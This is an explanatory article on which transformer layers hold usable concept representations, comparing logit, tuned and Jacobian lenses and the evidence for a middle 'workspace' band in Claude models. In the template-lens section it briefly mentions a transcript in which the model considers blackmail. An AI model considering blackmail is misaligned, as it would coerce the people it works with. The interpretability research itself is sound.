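# Which layers of a transformer hold its usable concept representations, and why the first and last layers are poor places to look for them

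## What a layer holds and what makes a representation privileged

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer in its stack adds to the values in that list. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network computes from its internal numbers, search these lists for concepts such as the language of a passage, the country a question concerns, or the unstated step between a question and its answer. A concept is easier to find at some layers than at others, and finding it at a layer does not establish that the model uses it there.

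### From a token to a prediction

Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the model first performs an embedding step, which uses a learned table to replace each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. From then on, the model keeps a running vector at each token position. Researchers call these vectors the residual stream. Every layer computes an update from the residual stream and adds it back in, so a late layer can get information from an early one only through these vectors.

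Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this way of describing the network, and *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026) condenses it into a few equations. Layer number *k* takes in the stream *s_k* and changes it in two steps:

$$a_k = s_k + \sum_j A_{k,j}(s_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = a_k + M_k(a_k)$$

Each *A* is one of the layer's attention heads and *M* is its MLP block, so *a_k* is the stream after attention has added its part and before the MLP block has. The stream starts out as the embedding, and a last matrix, the unembedding, turns its final value into scores. (Real models also rescale the vector along the way, which the equations leave out.)

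Attention is the only part of the network that moves information between positions. At the token "is", an attention head computes a query, a short vector that it compares with a key from each position so far. The better a key matches, the more weight its position gets. The head then adds up the value vectors from those positions, scaled by their weights, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "is". This is how information about France can reach the last token.

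The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block processes each position separately. Each of its many neurons multiplies the incoming vector by its input weights to get a single number, puts that number through a nonlinear function, and adds its output weights to the residual stream in proportion to the result. Saying that a component "reads" a concept from the residual stream means that its input weights respond to that concept.

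After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one score per vocabulary token. If the model predicts correctly, "Paris" scores highest.

The architecture constrains what the first and last layers can hold. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than the identity of the current token, while the vector at the last layer yields the next-token scores in one matrix multiplication. At "is", the first vector cannot contain France, because no attention head has run yet, and the last must favour "Paris", whatever else it contains. If the model holds "the country in question is France" at that position in a form that later steps can use, it must do so between these two layers. Only measurement can show how wide that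 region is and whether it has distinct boundaries.

### Concepts as directions

Individual neurons are poor units for this kind of search because they often respond to many unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers. The usual working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of residual-stream vectors. If *v* is a unit vector in the direction for France and *h* is the residual stream at some position, the inner product *v·h* roughly measures how strongly *h* represents France.

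A model needs to represent many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it fits them in by letting their directions overlap slightly, which works because only a few concepts are active at any moment. These overlaps can be small. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01 in absolute value, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. But a layer has so many neurons, and so many directions to compare them with, that some overlaps are large by chance. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a neuron's weights will line up noticeably with directions unrelated to its function. Anyone who claims that a component reads a concept therefore has to show that it responds to that concept's direction more than to random ones.

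*Talking Heads* (2024) found that layers in two language models communicate by writing features into small subspaces of the residual stream, which later layers read. One such subspace, in the older model GPT-2, has only three dimensions.

Researchers can find the direction for a concept with a linear probe. For verb tense, they collect residual-stream vectors from past-tense and present-tense sentences, then fit a direction that separates the two groups. The simplest version subtracts one group's average from the other's. Probes take little compute, but each one covers a single concept, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

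A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that, without being given a list of concepts, learns a large dictionary of directions such that a sum of a few of them comes close to any given residual-stream vector. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and someone has to work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it most. Gurnee and colleagues examined about a million such features halfway through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many SAE features track details that nobody would call concepts. The researchers give the example of a feature for the first digit of a page range in an academic citation. They also caution that SAE features need not match the units the model works in, and may combine things that should be separate.

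### Reading a concept and changing it

A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present and that a simple linear function can extract it, but not that the network extracts it too. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language summary of the research, illustrates this concern with a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers can change it and see whether the output changes. In one experiment, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, they applied the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a layer's vector into a ranked list of words. "Soccer" ranked high, and the model answered "Soccer". They then ran the prompt again, replacing the part of the vector along the Soccer direction with an equal amount of the Rugby direction and leaving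 everything else unchanged. This time the model answered "Rugby". If the representation had only recorded a choice made elsewhere, the swap would not have changed the answer.

It is easy to build a case that goes the other way. Suppose the residual stream at some layer is

$$h = c\,d + r,$$

where *c* is 1 if the passage is in Spanish and 0 if not, *d* is a unit direction, and *r* is everything else, at right angles to *d*. A probe pointing along *d* recovers *c* perfectly. A later neuron with input weights *w* receives

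$$w \cdot h = c\,(w \cdot d) + w \cdot r.$$

If *w·d* is zero for every later neuron and attention head, and for the unembedding, then *c* has no effect on the output (ignoring the rescaling), even though the concept is perfectly decodable. Such leftovers are to be expected because layers only add to the stream. A component that is no longer used stays in the vector until a later layer writes its negative.

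Real models don't fit this description exactly, but Gurnee and colleagues found something close to it. They gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never stated, with one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages. With a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens readout under all four tasks. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared at similar rates for each task.

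Then they swapped the Spanish direction for the French one at the tokens of the question. The model's answer changed from Spanish to French when it was asked to name the language, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for an author, and from the peseta to the franc when asked for the currency before the euro. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. It also still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text, even though the edit had relabelled the surrounding text as French. Across the eight passages, the answers that named the language or were inferred from it flipped on essentially every trial, while results on the other two tasks hardly changed.

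The model must use the information that a passage is in Spanish to continue it in Spanish. So it was using that information during the continuation, but not through the direction that the lens labels "Spanish". A researcher who inferred from the label that this direction caused the Spanish output would have been wrong.

Eight passages is a small sample. The edit also changed only the question's tokens, so later attention heads could still read whatever the passage's own tokens held about Spanish. But they could do the same when the model had to name the language, and there the same edit changed the answer, so this access does not explain the difference between the tasks.

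### Three meanings of "best layer"

For any given concept, "the best layer" might mean:

1. the layer where a probe decodes the concept most accurately;
2. the layer where changing the concept does most to change behaviour;
3. the layer where the largest number of later components read it.

These need not coincide, and taken alone the first two can point to unhelpful places. At the token "France", a probe can identify France at the first layer because every token has a different embedding. This result reflects the input and doesn't show whether the model has yet done anything with the idea of a country. In later layers, a probe may still decode a concept long after the last component has used it.

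Changes in behaviour can also be misleading evidence about what a layer holds. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France. If we replace the whole vector at "France" with the one for "China" at the first layer, the model should answer "Beijing", for the same reason that it would if someone had typed "China". An edit is better evidence about a particular layer when it changes the vector there only along one concept's direction. The edit also has to happen before the model has worked out the capital, because changing the country after that is too late to affect the answer.

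To test whether many computations share a representation, Gurnee and colleagues wrote prompts asking for different facts about France: its capital, language, continent and currency. They made the same France-to-China edit in each, and the answers became Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. As Anthropic notes, if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit could have changed at most one of the four answers. Countries were the category where such edits worked best, so this is a favourable example. A second approach uses the weights to measure how strongly later neurons and attention heads respond to a direction, compared with random directions. A concept that matters a great deal to one behaviour can still score poorly if only one narrow channel carries it.

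Here, a representation is "privileged" if the model can put it into words when asked and many later computations use it. Being decodable is not enough, and size is not a criterion. In Sonnet 4.5, the part of the activation that Gurnee and colleagues identify as reportable never accounts for more than a tenth of the total variance.

Verb tense is a useful contrast. The researchers built a probe for tense and removed from it everything that lined up with the reportable directions. Past-tense sentences still shifted the probe's output by about six standard deviations, but the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list. The model represented tense strongly and in a form that a probe could decode, but the label was not among the concepts it could readily report.

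### The claim and the layer numbers

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the concepts Claude can put into words and reason with occupy a middle band of its layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. On their account, the layers before the band mostly process the input, and the few after it prepare the next token. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses. Anthropic does not release the weights of these models, so outsiders cannot rerun the measurements on them, but it published code for the method and a demonstration on models whose weights are public.

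The researchers got these percentages by sampling 25 evenly spaced layers of the residual stream and numbering them from L0 to L100, so L50 is halfway through the model however many layers it has. Neighbouring samples are about four points apart, and the one before L38 is L33, so a change that first appears at L38 could have happened anywhere after L33. The stated band includes 14 of the 25 sampled layers.

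The researchers call the early layers "sensory", the middle band the "workspace" and the late layers "motor". These names come from global workspace theory, an account of the brain in which information becomes conscious when a shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised processes. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison with the brain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. The measurements of depth do not depend on this comparison, and the plainer names "early layers", "middle band" and "late layers" refer to the same regions.

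## How the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses read a layer

Most of the evidence for those boundaries comes from lens readouts. Besides the Jacobian lens, researchers mainly use the logit lens and the tuned lens. All three end with the model's own last step, the unembedding, but they differ in what they do to the vector first. If a lens doesn't suit a layer, its output there is nonsense, and the layer looks empty even if it isn't.

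### The logit lens

The logit lens goes straight to the last step. It takes the residual stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$, rescales it with the model's final normalisation, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It computes token scores, called logits, from a layer's activations, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. These probabilities are the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

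The logit lens is a fair approximation near the end of the model, because few layers remain and each one only adds to the vector. It is less accurate at earlier layers, because the layers that follow also move information from one direction to another. If the representation of France lies along one direction at a middle layer and another at the output, multiplying the middle-layer vector by $W_U$ compares it with the wrong directions.

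According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens favours certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers, and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues proposed learning a correction for each layer. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) writes this out as

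$$T_\ell(h) = A_\ell h + b_\ell,$$

where $A_\ell$ is a matrix and $b_\ell$ is a fixed vector, the bias. The tuned lens applies this map and then the unembedding. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the result comes as close as possible to the model's real next-token probabilities. The measure of closeness is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ.

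This training target can make the lens skip intermediate steps. Suppose the vector at a middle layer represents Mars, and in the training text the model usually goes from Mars to the answer "red". A map that turns this vector into "red" will then match the output better than one that turns it into "Mars", so training favours the first map. The resulting lens predicts the answer well but doesn't show the step that led to it. Gurnee and colleagues call the target correlational rather than causal.

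### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens (J-lens) of Gurnee and colleagues measures how the rest of the network responds to small changes in the residual stream vector. Changing the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ shifts the final-layer vectors at that position and at every later position $t'$. If the change is small enough, each shift is a linear function of it. The Jacobian is the matrix that converts the change into the shift. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which number *i* of the final vector changes as number *j* of the earlier vector changes.

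Each Jacobian belongs to one prompt and one pair of positions. The lens uses their average,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, which the researchers drew from text resembling the model's pretraining data. It then reads a layer as

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

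If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is, this formula becomes the logit lens.

Averaging over contexts separates a concept's general effect on the model's output from its effect in a single prompt. In a multiple-choice question where France is option B, strengthening the France direction would make the answer "B" more likely, while in a question about capitals it would favour "Paris". Across a thousand unrelated texts, these effects mostly average out, leaving those that recur in many texts, such as making the word "France" more likely later in the text. As *U-Space* (2026) notes, the matrix is specific to a model version rather than a task, so researchers can compute it once and reuse it.

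The J-lens also benefits from counting later positions. The logit lens scores candidates for the next word, while the J-lens also counts the effect on the model's output a few tokens later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's invitation, uses the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model looks up basketball at the token "Jordan", before the prompt mentions sport and when "basketball" is an unlikely next word. Gurnee and colleagues tried a version restricted to the current position, and the review points out that it beat the logit lens only mildly, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions. But the review also reports the developers' impression that the restricted version still reads earlier layers better than the logit lens does, which their scores may not capture.

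Position pairs contribute very unevenly to the average. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly each position affects itself and later ones, and found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total effect. The strong pairs were mainly of two kinds: positions acting on themselves or their near neighbours, and a few positions that influence many others or receive influence from many. The lens recovered intermediate concepts better when the researchers built it from only the top 10% to 20% of positions by strength. They describe the work as still in progress.

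Computing $J_\ell$ takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream for each prompt. The code sums over later positions instead of averaging. If every pair of positions counts equally, this changes only the overall size of $J_\ell$, which the normalisation removes. The method doesn't need a thousand prompts. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the logit and tuned lenses with as few as ten. The outside reviewer's team used 25 prompts for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. For a much larger Qwen model they used four, which took about an hour on eight H200 chips.

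On Sonnet 4.5, the "final" vector in the formula comes from the penultimate layer, so the derivatives skip the last transformer block. Gurnee and colleagues found that including this block sometimes added noise to the readouts, perhaps because it specialises in adjusting next-token probabilities. Skipping it slightly improved the recovery of intermediate concepts. They also tried holding the attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives, which could increase the causal effect of the resulting directions. Overall, they judged their results robust to such choices.

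### A two-dimensional example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "Mars" and (0, 1) for "red". At some middle layer, let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 1.0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The logit lens multiplies each token's row by *h*. This gives "Mars" a score of 0.2 and "red" a score of 1.0, so the top token is "red". The J-lens first computes *Jh* = (1.0, 0.2), which swaps the two scores and makes "Mars" the top token. If the normalisation divides by the root mean square, each lens gives its top token a probability of about 0.75.

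The matrix *J* swaps the two numbers, which means that the later layers turn the second number into the first. A large second number therefore stands for Mars at this layer, although it would stand for "red" at the output. The logit lens mislabels the direction for Mars as "red"; it has not detected the answer early.

A tuned lens could also read "red" here, but for a different reason. If the model usually went on to say "red" when the second number was large, training would teach the lens to turn a large second number into "red". The lens would then predict the output well without accurately describing what the layer holds.

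### Why a derivative differs from a trained map

Both the J-lens and the tuned lens replace the rest of the network with a simple map, so it is not obvious that they should give such different results. Yan and colleagues worked out when an average derivative would agree with ordinary least-squares regression, a close relative of the tuned lens's training. Let *f(h)* be the average final vector at present and future positions, as a function of the vector *h* at an earlier layer. If *h* follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions), then a result known as Stein's lemma gives

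$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h),h)\;\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The left side is the average Jacobian, and the right side is the slope that best predicts *f(h)* from *h*. For Gaussian activations, averaging the Jacobian and fitting a linear prediction would therefore give the same matrix.

Real activations are not Gaussian. For example, a concept may be clearly present or clearly absent, with little in between. Suppose *h* is a single number that is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, each half the time, and let *f(h)* = tanh(5*h*), a curve that is steep near zero and almost flat near 1 and −1. The regression slope is almost exactly 1, because *f(h)* nearly equals *h* at both values. The average derivative is about 0.001, because nudging *h* at either value barely changes *f(h)*.

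If *f* stands for a conclusion that later layers compute from a concept, such as "red" from Mars, regression attributes that conclusion to the earlier layer, while the derivative leaves it out. As the outside review explains informally, a tiny change to a concept doesn't trigger the further processing that the whole concept would. Regression also picks up anything that tends to accompany *h*, including information at other positions, whereas the derivative measures only the effect of changing *h*.

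For the same reason, the J-lens will underestimate or miss a concept if a small change in the concept's representation barely affects how likely the model is to produce its name. Averaging over many contexts helps only if the change has a larger effect in some of them.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a J-lens vector: the direction at layer $\ell$ that, averaged over contexts, disposes the model to say that token. In the example above, the J-lens vector for "Mars" is (0, 1) and the one for "red" is (1, 0). A token's score is the inner product of its J-lens vector with *h*, up to the normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact direction for a token *w* when the normalisation also multiplies each dimension by a learned factor:

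$$d_\ell(w) = J_\ell^\top\,\Gamma^\top u_w,$$

where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding row written as a column, and $\Gamma$ is the diagonal matrix of those factors.

A real vocabulary has many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. The J-lens vectors can therefore span the whole space, and many different combinations of them can produce any given activation. Without restrictions on these combinations, every activation would count as verbalizable.

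Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space at a layer as the set of vectors that can be written as a weighted sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set *k* no higher than 25, because at a typical position in the middle band, adding further J-lens vectors improved the reconstruction of the activation less than adding random directions did.

Despite its name, the J-space is a union of cones, one for each choice of *k* vectors, and not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and the negative of each. In the two-dimensional example with *k* = 1, the J-space consists of two rays from the origin, through (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of those two points, (1, 1), lies on neither ray, and neither does (−1, 0), the negative of the first. With *k* = 25, the sum of two activations that each need 25 vectors can need 50.

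So no single matrix can extract the J-space part of an activation. Instead, the researchers search for it with an algorithm called gradient pursuit. At each step, the algorithm adds the J-lens vector that best matches the part of the activation not yet accounted for, then adjusts the amount of each vector. It repeats this until it has used *k* vectors. Their sum approximates the nearest point in the J-space, and the remainder is the non-J-space part.

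A token can rank high in the readout and still be missing from this decomposition. If the J-lens vectors for "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" point in similar directions, all three score well, but one may be enough to reconstruct the activation. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.24 between a tracked concept's rank in the readout and its amount in the decomposition, and the amount was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. A word at the top of a J-lens list is evidence that the activation points towards saying it, but this doesn't show that the word belongs to the activation's J-space part.

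### Which lens finds the unspoken step

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt that required Sonnet 4.5 to identify Mars as a step towards the answer "red". The top J-lens token was "color" in the early part of the middle band, then "Mars" and finally "red" in later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below L58 it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from L38 onwards.

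Someone using only the logit lens would conclude that layers L38 to L58 held nothing readable. The tuned lens would instead lead them to conclude that the model had already reached its answer by L38.

The tuned lens did the same on other prompts. It showed whitespace when the next token was a space or a line break, as in a rhyming poem, and the next letter when the prompt was the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. The intermediate concepts sometimes appeared below these predictions in its list.

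*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has a similar example from Gemma 3 4B, a small public model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first in layers 22 to 24.

How much the J-lens and logit lens differ depends on the model. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers several times. When one of them was describing a sport without naming it, the J-lens gave the sport's name a probability of 0.54 at a middle layer, while the logit lens returned pieces of punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001. In another, Huginn-0125, the logit lens already found the right word, though weakly. The researchers picked these readouts as illustrations, so they don't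 show how often either pattern occurs.

For a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts: multi-hop questions, associations, multilingual prompts, order-of-operations arithmetic, poetry and typos. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept that was neither in the input nor the same as the output. They chose one token position per prompt and checked whether the concept's name appeared among the lens's top *k* tokens at any layer. Pass@k is the share of concepts found this way. If a lens puts 60 of 100 concepts in its top five at some layer, its pass@5 is 0.6. To get a single score, they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of *k* and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the concept first would score 1.

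The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop questions and associations but substantial for the other four. The tuned lens scored lowest and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the readout position was a full stop or a line break and the next token carried little information about the concept.

This score counts a concept as found whichever layer it appears at, so it can't show which lens finds concepts earlier. The outside review suggests that the score may understate the J-lens's advantage in earlier layers, since a concept that only the J-lens can read at L45 may still be present at L75, where the logit lens can read it too.

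The researchers also tested whether the model used the directions that each lens identified. They removed the part of the residual stream along a lens's vector for the intermediate concept and measured the change in the output probabilities. On multi-hop questions, removing J-lens directions caused roughly twice as large a change, measured in KL divergence, as removing the other lenses' directions. Swapping the coordinates of two concepts also redirected the answer more often along J-lens directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the logit and tuned lenses as mainly tools for decoding. That description fits these results only loosely, because both lenses' directions affected the output, though less than the J-lens directions did.

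The lenses rank differently when judged by how closely they match the model's next-token probabilities. The tuned lens does best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens does worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues see this as an advantage, because they built the J-lens to expose intermediate concepts rather than predict the answer early.

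*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, shows how much a comparison of lenses can depend on the score used. The J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. But the main score was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, on which the J-lens also did worst in Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens was also worse at predicting tokens one to five places ahead, which is stronger evidence against it because counting later positions should help there. Still, neither test involved an unspoken intermediate step, the models were very small, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

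The outside reviewer's team got mixed results when they tried to replicate the tests on a larger model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using new prompt sets adapted to its abilities. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The reviewer also counted associations as a success, despite poor scores, because related words ranked well. Poetry and arithmetic failed, which the reviewer thought might be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. On multi-hop questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those swaps are poor evidence that the model went through the intermediate step. The reviewer suspected that the questions were too easy and used pairs, such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

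In Sonnet 4.5, disagreement between the logit lens and the J-lens matters most in the first part of the middle band. Before the band, no two lenses agree on a top token, and the tuned lens predicts the output better than the logit lens only because of its fixed bias. From about L38 to L58, the average cosine similarity between the J-lens and logit-lens vectors for the same token rises from near zero to about 0.7, but the two lenses' top tokens still rarely match. Their readouts converge between about L62 and L92, while the tuned lens's readout still differs from both. In the last few layers, all three agree. Using the logit lens alone would therefore make the middle band seem to start about 20 points too late on many prompts.

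### What the Jacobian lens leaves out

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate entries, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. In some models each digit is a separate token, so the J-lens has no vector for a number such as 22, even if the model uses a single direction for it.

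The list also doesn't show how its concepts relate to each other. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all rank high, the model may represent the fact that spiders have eight legs, but the same three words could rank high for other reasons.

Some readouts make no sense, even in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these come from noise in the averaging, concepts without a single-token name, or real content they fail to recognise, and they haven't measured how often such readouts occur. An unintelligible readout is therefore weak evidence that a layer holds no concepts.

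The researchers' template lens partly addresses the single-token limit. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write short passages that lead up to the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the residual-stream vectors at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The word's direction at that layer is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

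where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the vectors over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By Stein's lemma, this would approximate a J-lens vector if the activations were Gaussian.

On a transcript in which the model considers blackmail, the J-lens showed only the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". Across 126 multi-hop prompts, the J-lens did much worse as the intermediate concept's name grew from one token to four, but the template lens's success rate stayed roughly constant. The template lens was slightly worse than the J-lens for single-token names.

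The template lens needs a vocabulary chosen in advance and a few hundred runs of the model for each word. Some words also rank high on many transcripts where they seem irrelevant, and the researchers filtered them out. Because the method learns from what the model is about to output, its readings of early layers sometimes show the eventual answer too soon, as the tuned lens's do.

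## Where the middle band begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues placed the edges of the band in Sonnet 4.5 by computing five statistics across the 25 sampled layers and looking for depths where several of them change together. One statistic describes how a layer's J-lens vectors are arranged, and another describes how many dimensions they fill. The other three describe the lens's output on ordinary text.

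### How the J-lens vectors change with depth

At one layer, the J-lens vectors for "France" and "Spain" may point in similar directions, while the vector for "banana" points in a very different one. If another layer has the same pattern of similarities across the whole vocabulary, the two layers arrange words in the same way, even if all the vectors have rotated between them.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) turns this comparison into a number. Let the rows of a matrix $X_a$ be the J-lens vectors of layer *a*, after subtracting the average row from each. In the usual linear form of CKA, the similarity of layers *a* and *b* is

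$$\text{CKA}(a,b) = \frac{\lVert X_a^\top X_b\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_a^\top X_a\rVert_F\,\lVert X_b^\top X_b\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match up to an overall scale, and close to 0 when they are unrelated.

The researchers measured the similarity between every pair of layers and found three blocks: roughly the first third of the layers, a long middle block, and the last few layers. Layers are more similar within a block than across blocks.

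CKA shows where the arrangement of representations changes, but not which block of layers holds concepts. The researchers chose the middle block by elimination, because the architecture constrains the first and last layers.

They caution that the transition is more gradual in some models, sometimes with smaller blocks inside the large ones. They also note that sampling only 25 layers makes the boundaries look sharper than they are, because a steady decline in similarity between two sampled layers looks like a jump on the plot.

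The second statistic is the effective dimension of the J-lens vectors, which is the fraction of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture a given share of their variance. If the variances along four dimensions are 90, 6, 3 and 1, one dimension captures 90% of the total and the fraction is 0.25. If the four variances are equal, capturing 90% takes all four dimensions and the fraction is 1.

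This fraction is small in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5, meaning the J-lens vectors for the entire vocabulary lie close to a small subspace. It rises sharply around L38, where the vectors spread out to span most of the residual stream. It rises again, less sharply, near the end of the network. The average Jacobian approaches the identity matrix there, so the J-lens vectors approach the rows of the unembedding and fill as many dimensions as those rows do. Effective dimension therefore marks both edges of the middle band, the early one more clearly.

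### How the readouts change with depth

The researchers then ran the lens on a large set of activations. At a layer with nothing to read, one would expect the token scores to look like random noise. Excess kurtosis measures how far they depart from it. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens with scores $s_w$, mean $\bar{s}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{s_w-\bar{s}}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3.$$

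Subtracting 3 makes the excess kurtosis of a Gaussian distribution zero. The fourth power makes excess kurtosis very sensitive to a few extreme scores. Suppose a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, and the scores are Gaussian noise except for ten tokens that score 20 standard deviations above the mean of the rest. Those ten tokens are 0.01% of the vocabulary, but they raise the excess kurtosis from 0 to about 14.6.

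In Sonnet 4.5, the measure stays near zero for about the first third of the layers, then rises, and falls in the last few. The researchers place the start of the band at this rise because the readouts before it are barely distinguishable from noise.

Another statistic, autocorrelation, measures persistence by how often the top token in the readout at one position is also the top token a few positions later. Some tokens might rank first at so many positions that they would often repeat by chance, so the researchers compared this rate with the rate after shuffling the positions. They counted only the excess over the shuffled rate as persistence.

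Persistence is close to the shuffled level in the early layers, rises sharply around the same depth as the other measures, stays high across the middle, and falls back towards the shuffled level in the last layers. A passage about France can keep "France" relevant for many tokens, but the current token and the prediction of the next one change at every position. A layer whose readout mostly reflects either one shows little persistence, so this curve distinguishes the middle band from the layers on both sides.

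The last statistic is next-token accuracy, the share of positions at which the model's own top prediction appears among the lens's top *k* tokens. It is near zero through most of the early layers, rises slightly where the band begins, climbs slowly across it, and increases sharply in the final few layers. The researchers place the end of the band at this sharp increase, where the readout shifts from mostly intermediate concepts to mostly the next word.

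### How firm the two edges are

The limits of L38 and L92 are based on these curves. The early limit has more support because kurtosis, persistence and effective dimension all rise there, as does the number of active J-lens vectors, described below.

The late edge depends mainly on the jump in next-token accuracy and the fall in persistence. Only two of the 25 evenly spaced samples, L96 and L100, lie beyond L92, so very few points determine the shape of the curves there. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they drew this boundary from the statistics, somewhat after the fact, without a principled definition of what separates workspace representations from output ones. The next token sometimes appears in the readout well inside the band, but less reliably than at the end. Some late change is inevitable because the lens must become a next-token readout as the average Jacobian approaches the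 identity. The measurements show that most of this change happens in the last tenth of the network.

All five statistics come from the same average Jacobian, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be. If the lens failed at some depth, several of the curves could change there at once. The researchers say they cannot rule this out for the first third of the model, although an experiment that uses ambiguous inputs and does not depend on the lens also shows a change at about the same depth.

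The lens also favours directions along which a small change grows from layer to layer, stays roughly constant across token positions, and has a consistent effect in different contexts, as Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B. (2026) derive in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*. High persistence in the middle band is therefore partly to be expected, because the method looks for stable directions. This is less of a problem for locating the band's edge. The lens is built the same way at every layer, so its preference for stable directions doesn't by itself explain why persistence is near the shuffled level at L33 and much higher soon after.

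*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* grants that the workspace hypothesis made useful predictions about the lens, but warns that it is easy to read too much into post-hoc analysis of such results. The safest reading of the band's edges is that they mark where several curves bend in one model.

### How much the band holds at once

Occupancy is the number of J-lens vectors active at a position, counted until another J-lens vector would improve the fit less than another random direction would. It is near zero through the first third of the layers, then rises to a plateau across the middle band, where the median is about 25, though the count varies with context. The usual limit of 25 vectors in the sparse decomposition comes from this count.

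The figure given earlier for the share of variance these vectors explain, at most 10%, already allows for chance. The algorithm can choose from the whole vocabulary, so it would fit part of any vector, even a random one. At each of five layers in the band, the researchers subtracted the variance that an equally large set of random directions explained. Most of what a middle layer holds is therefore not readable concepts, and a method that looks for the largest components of an activation could easily miss the concepts that are there.

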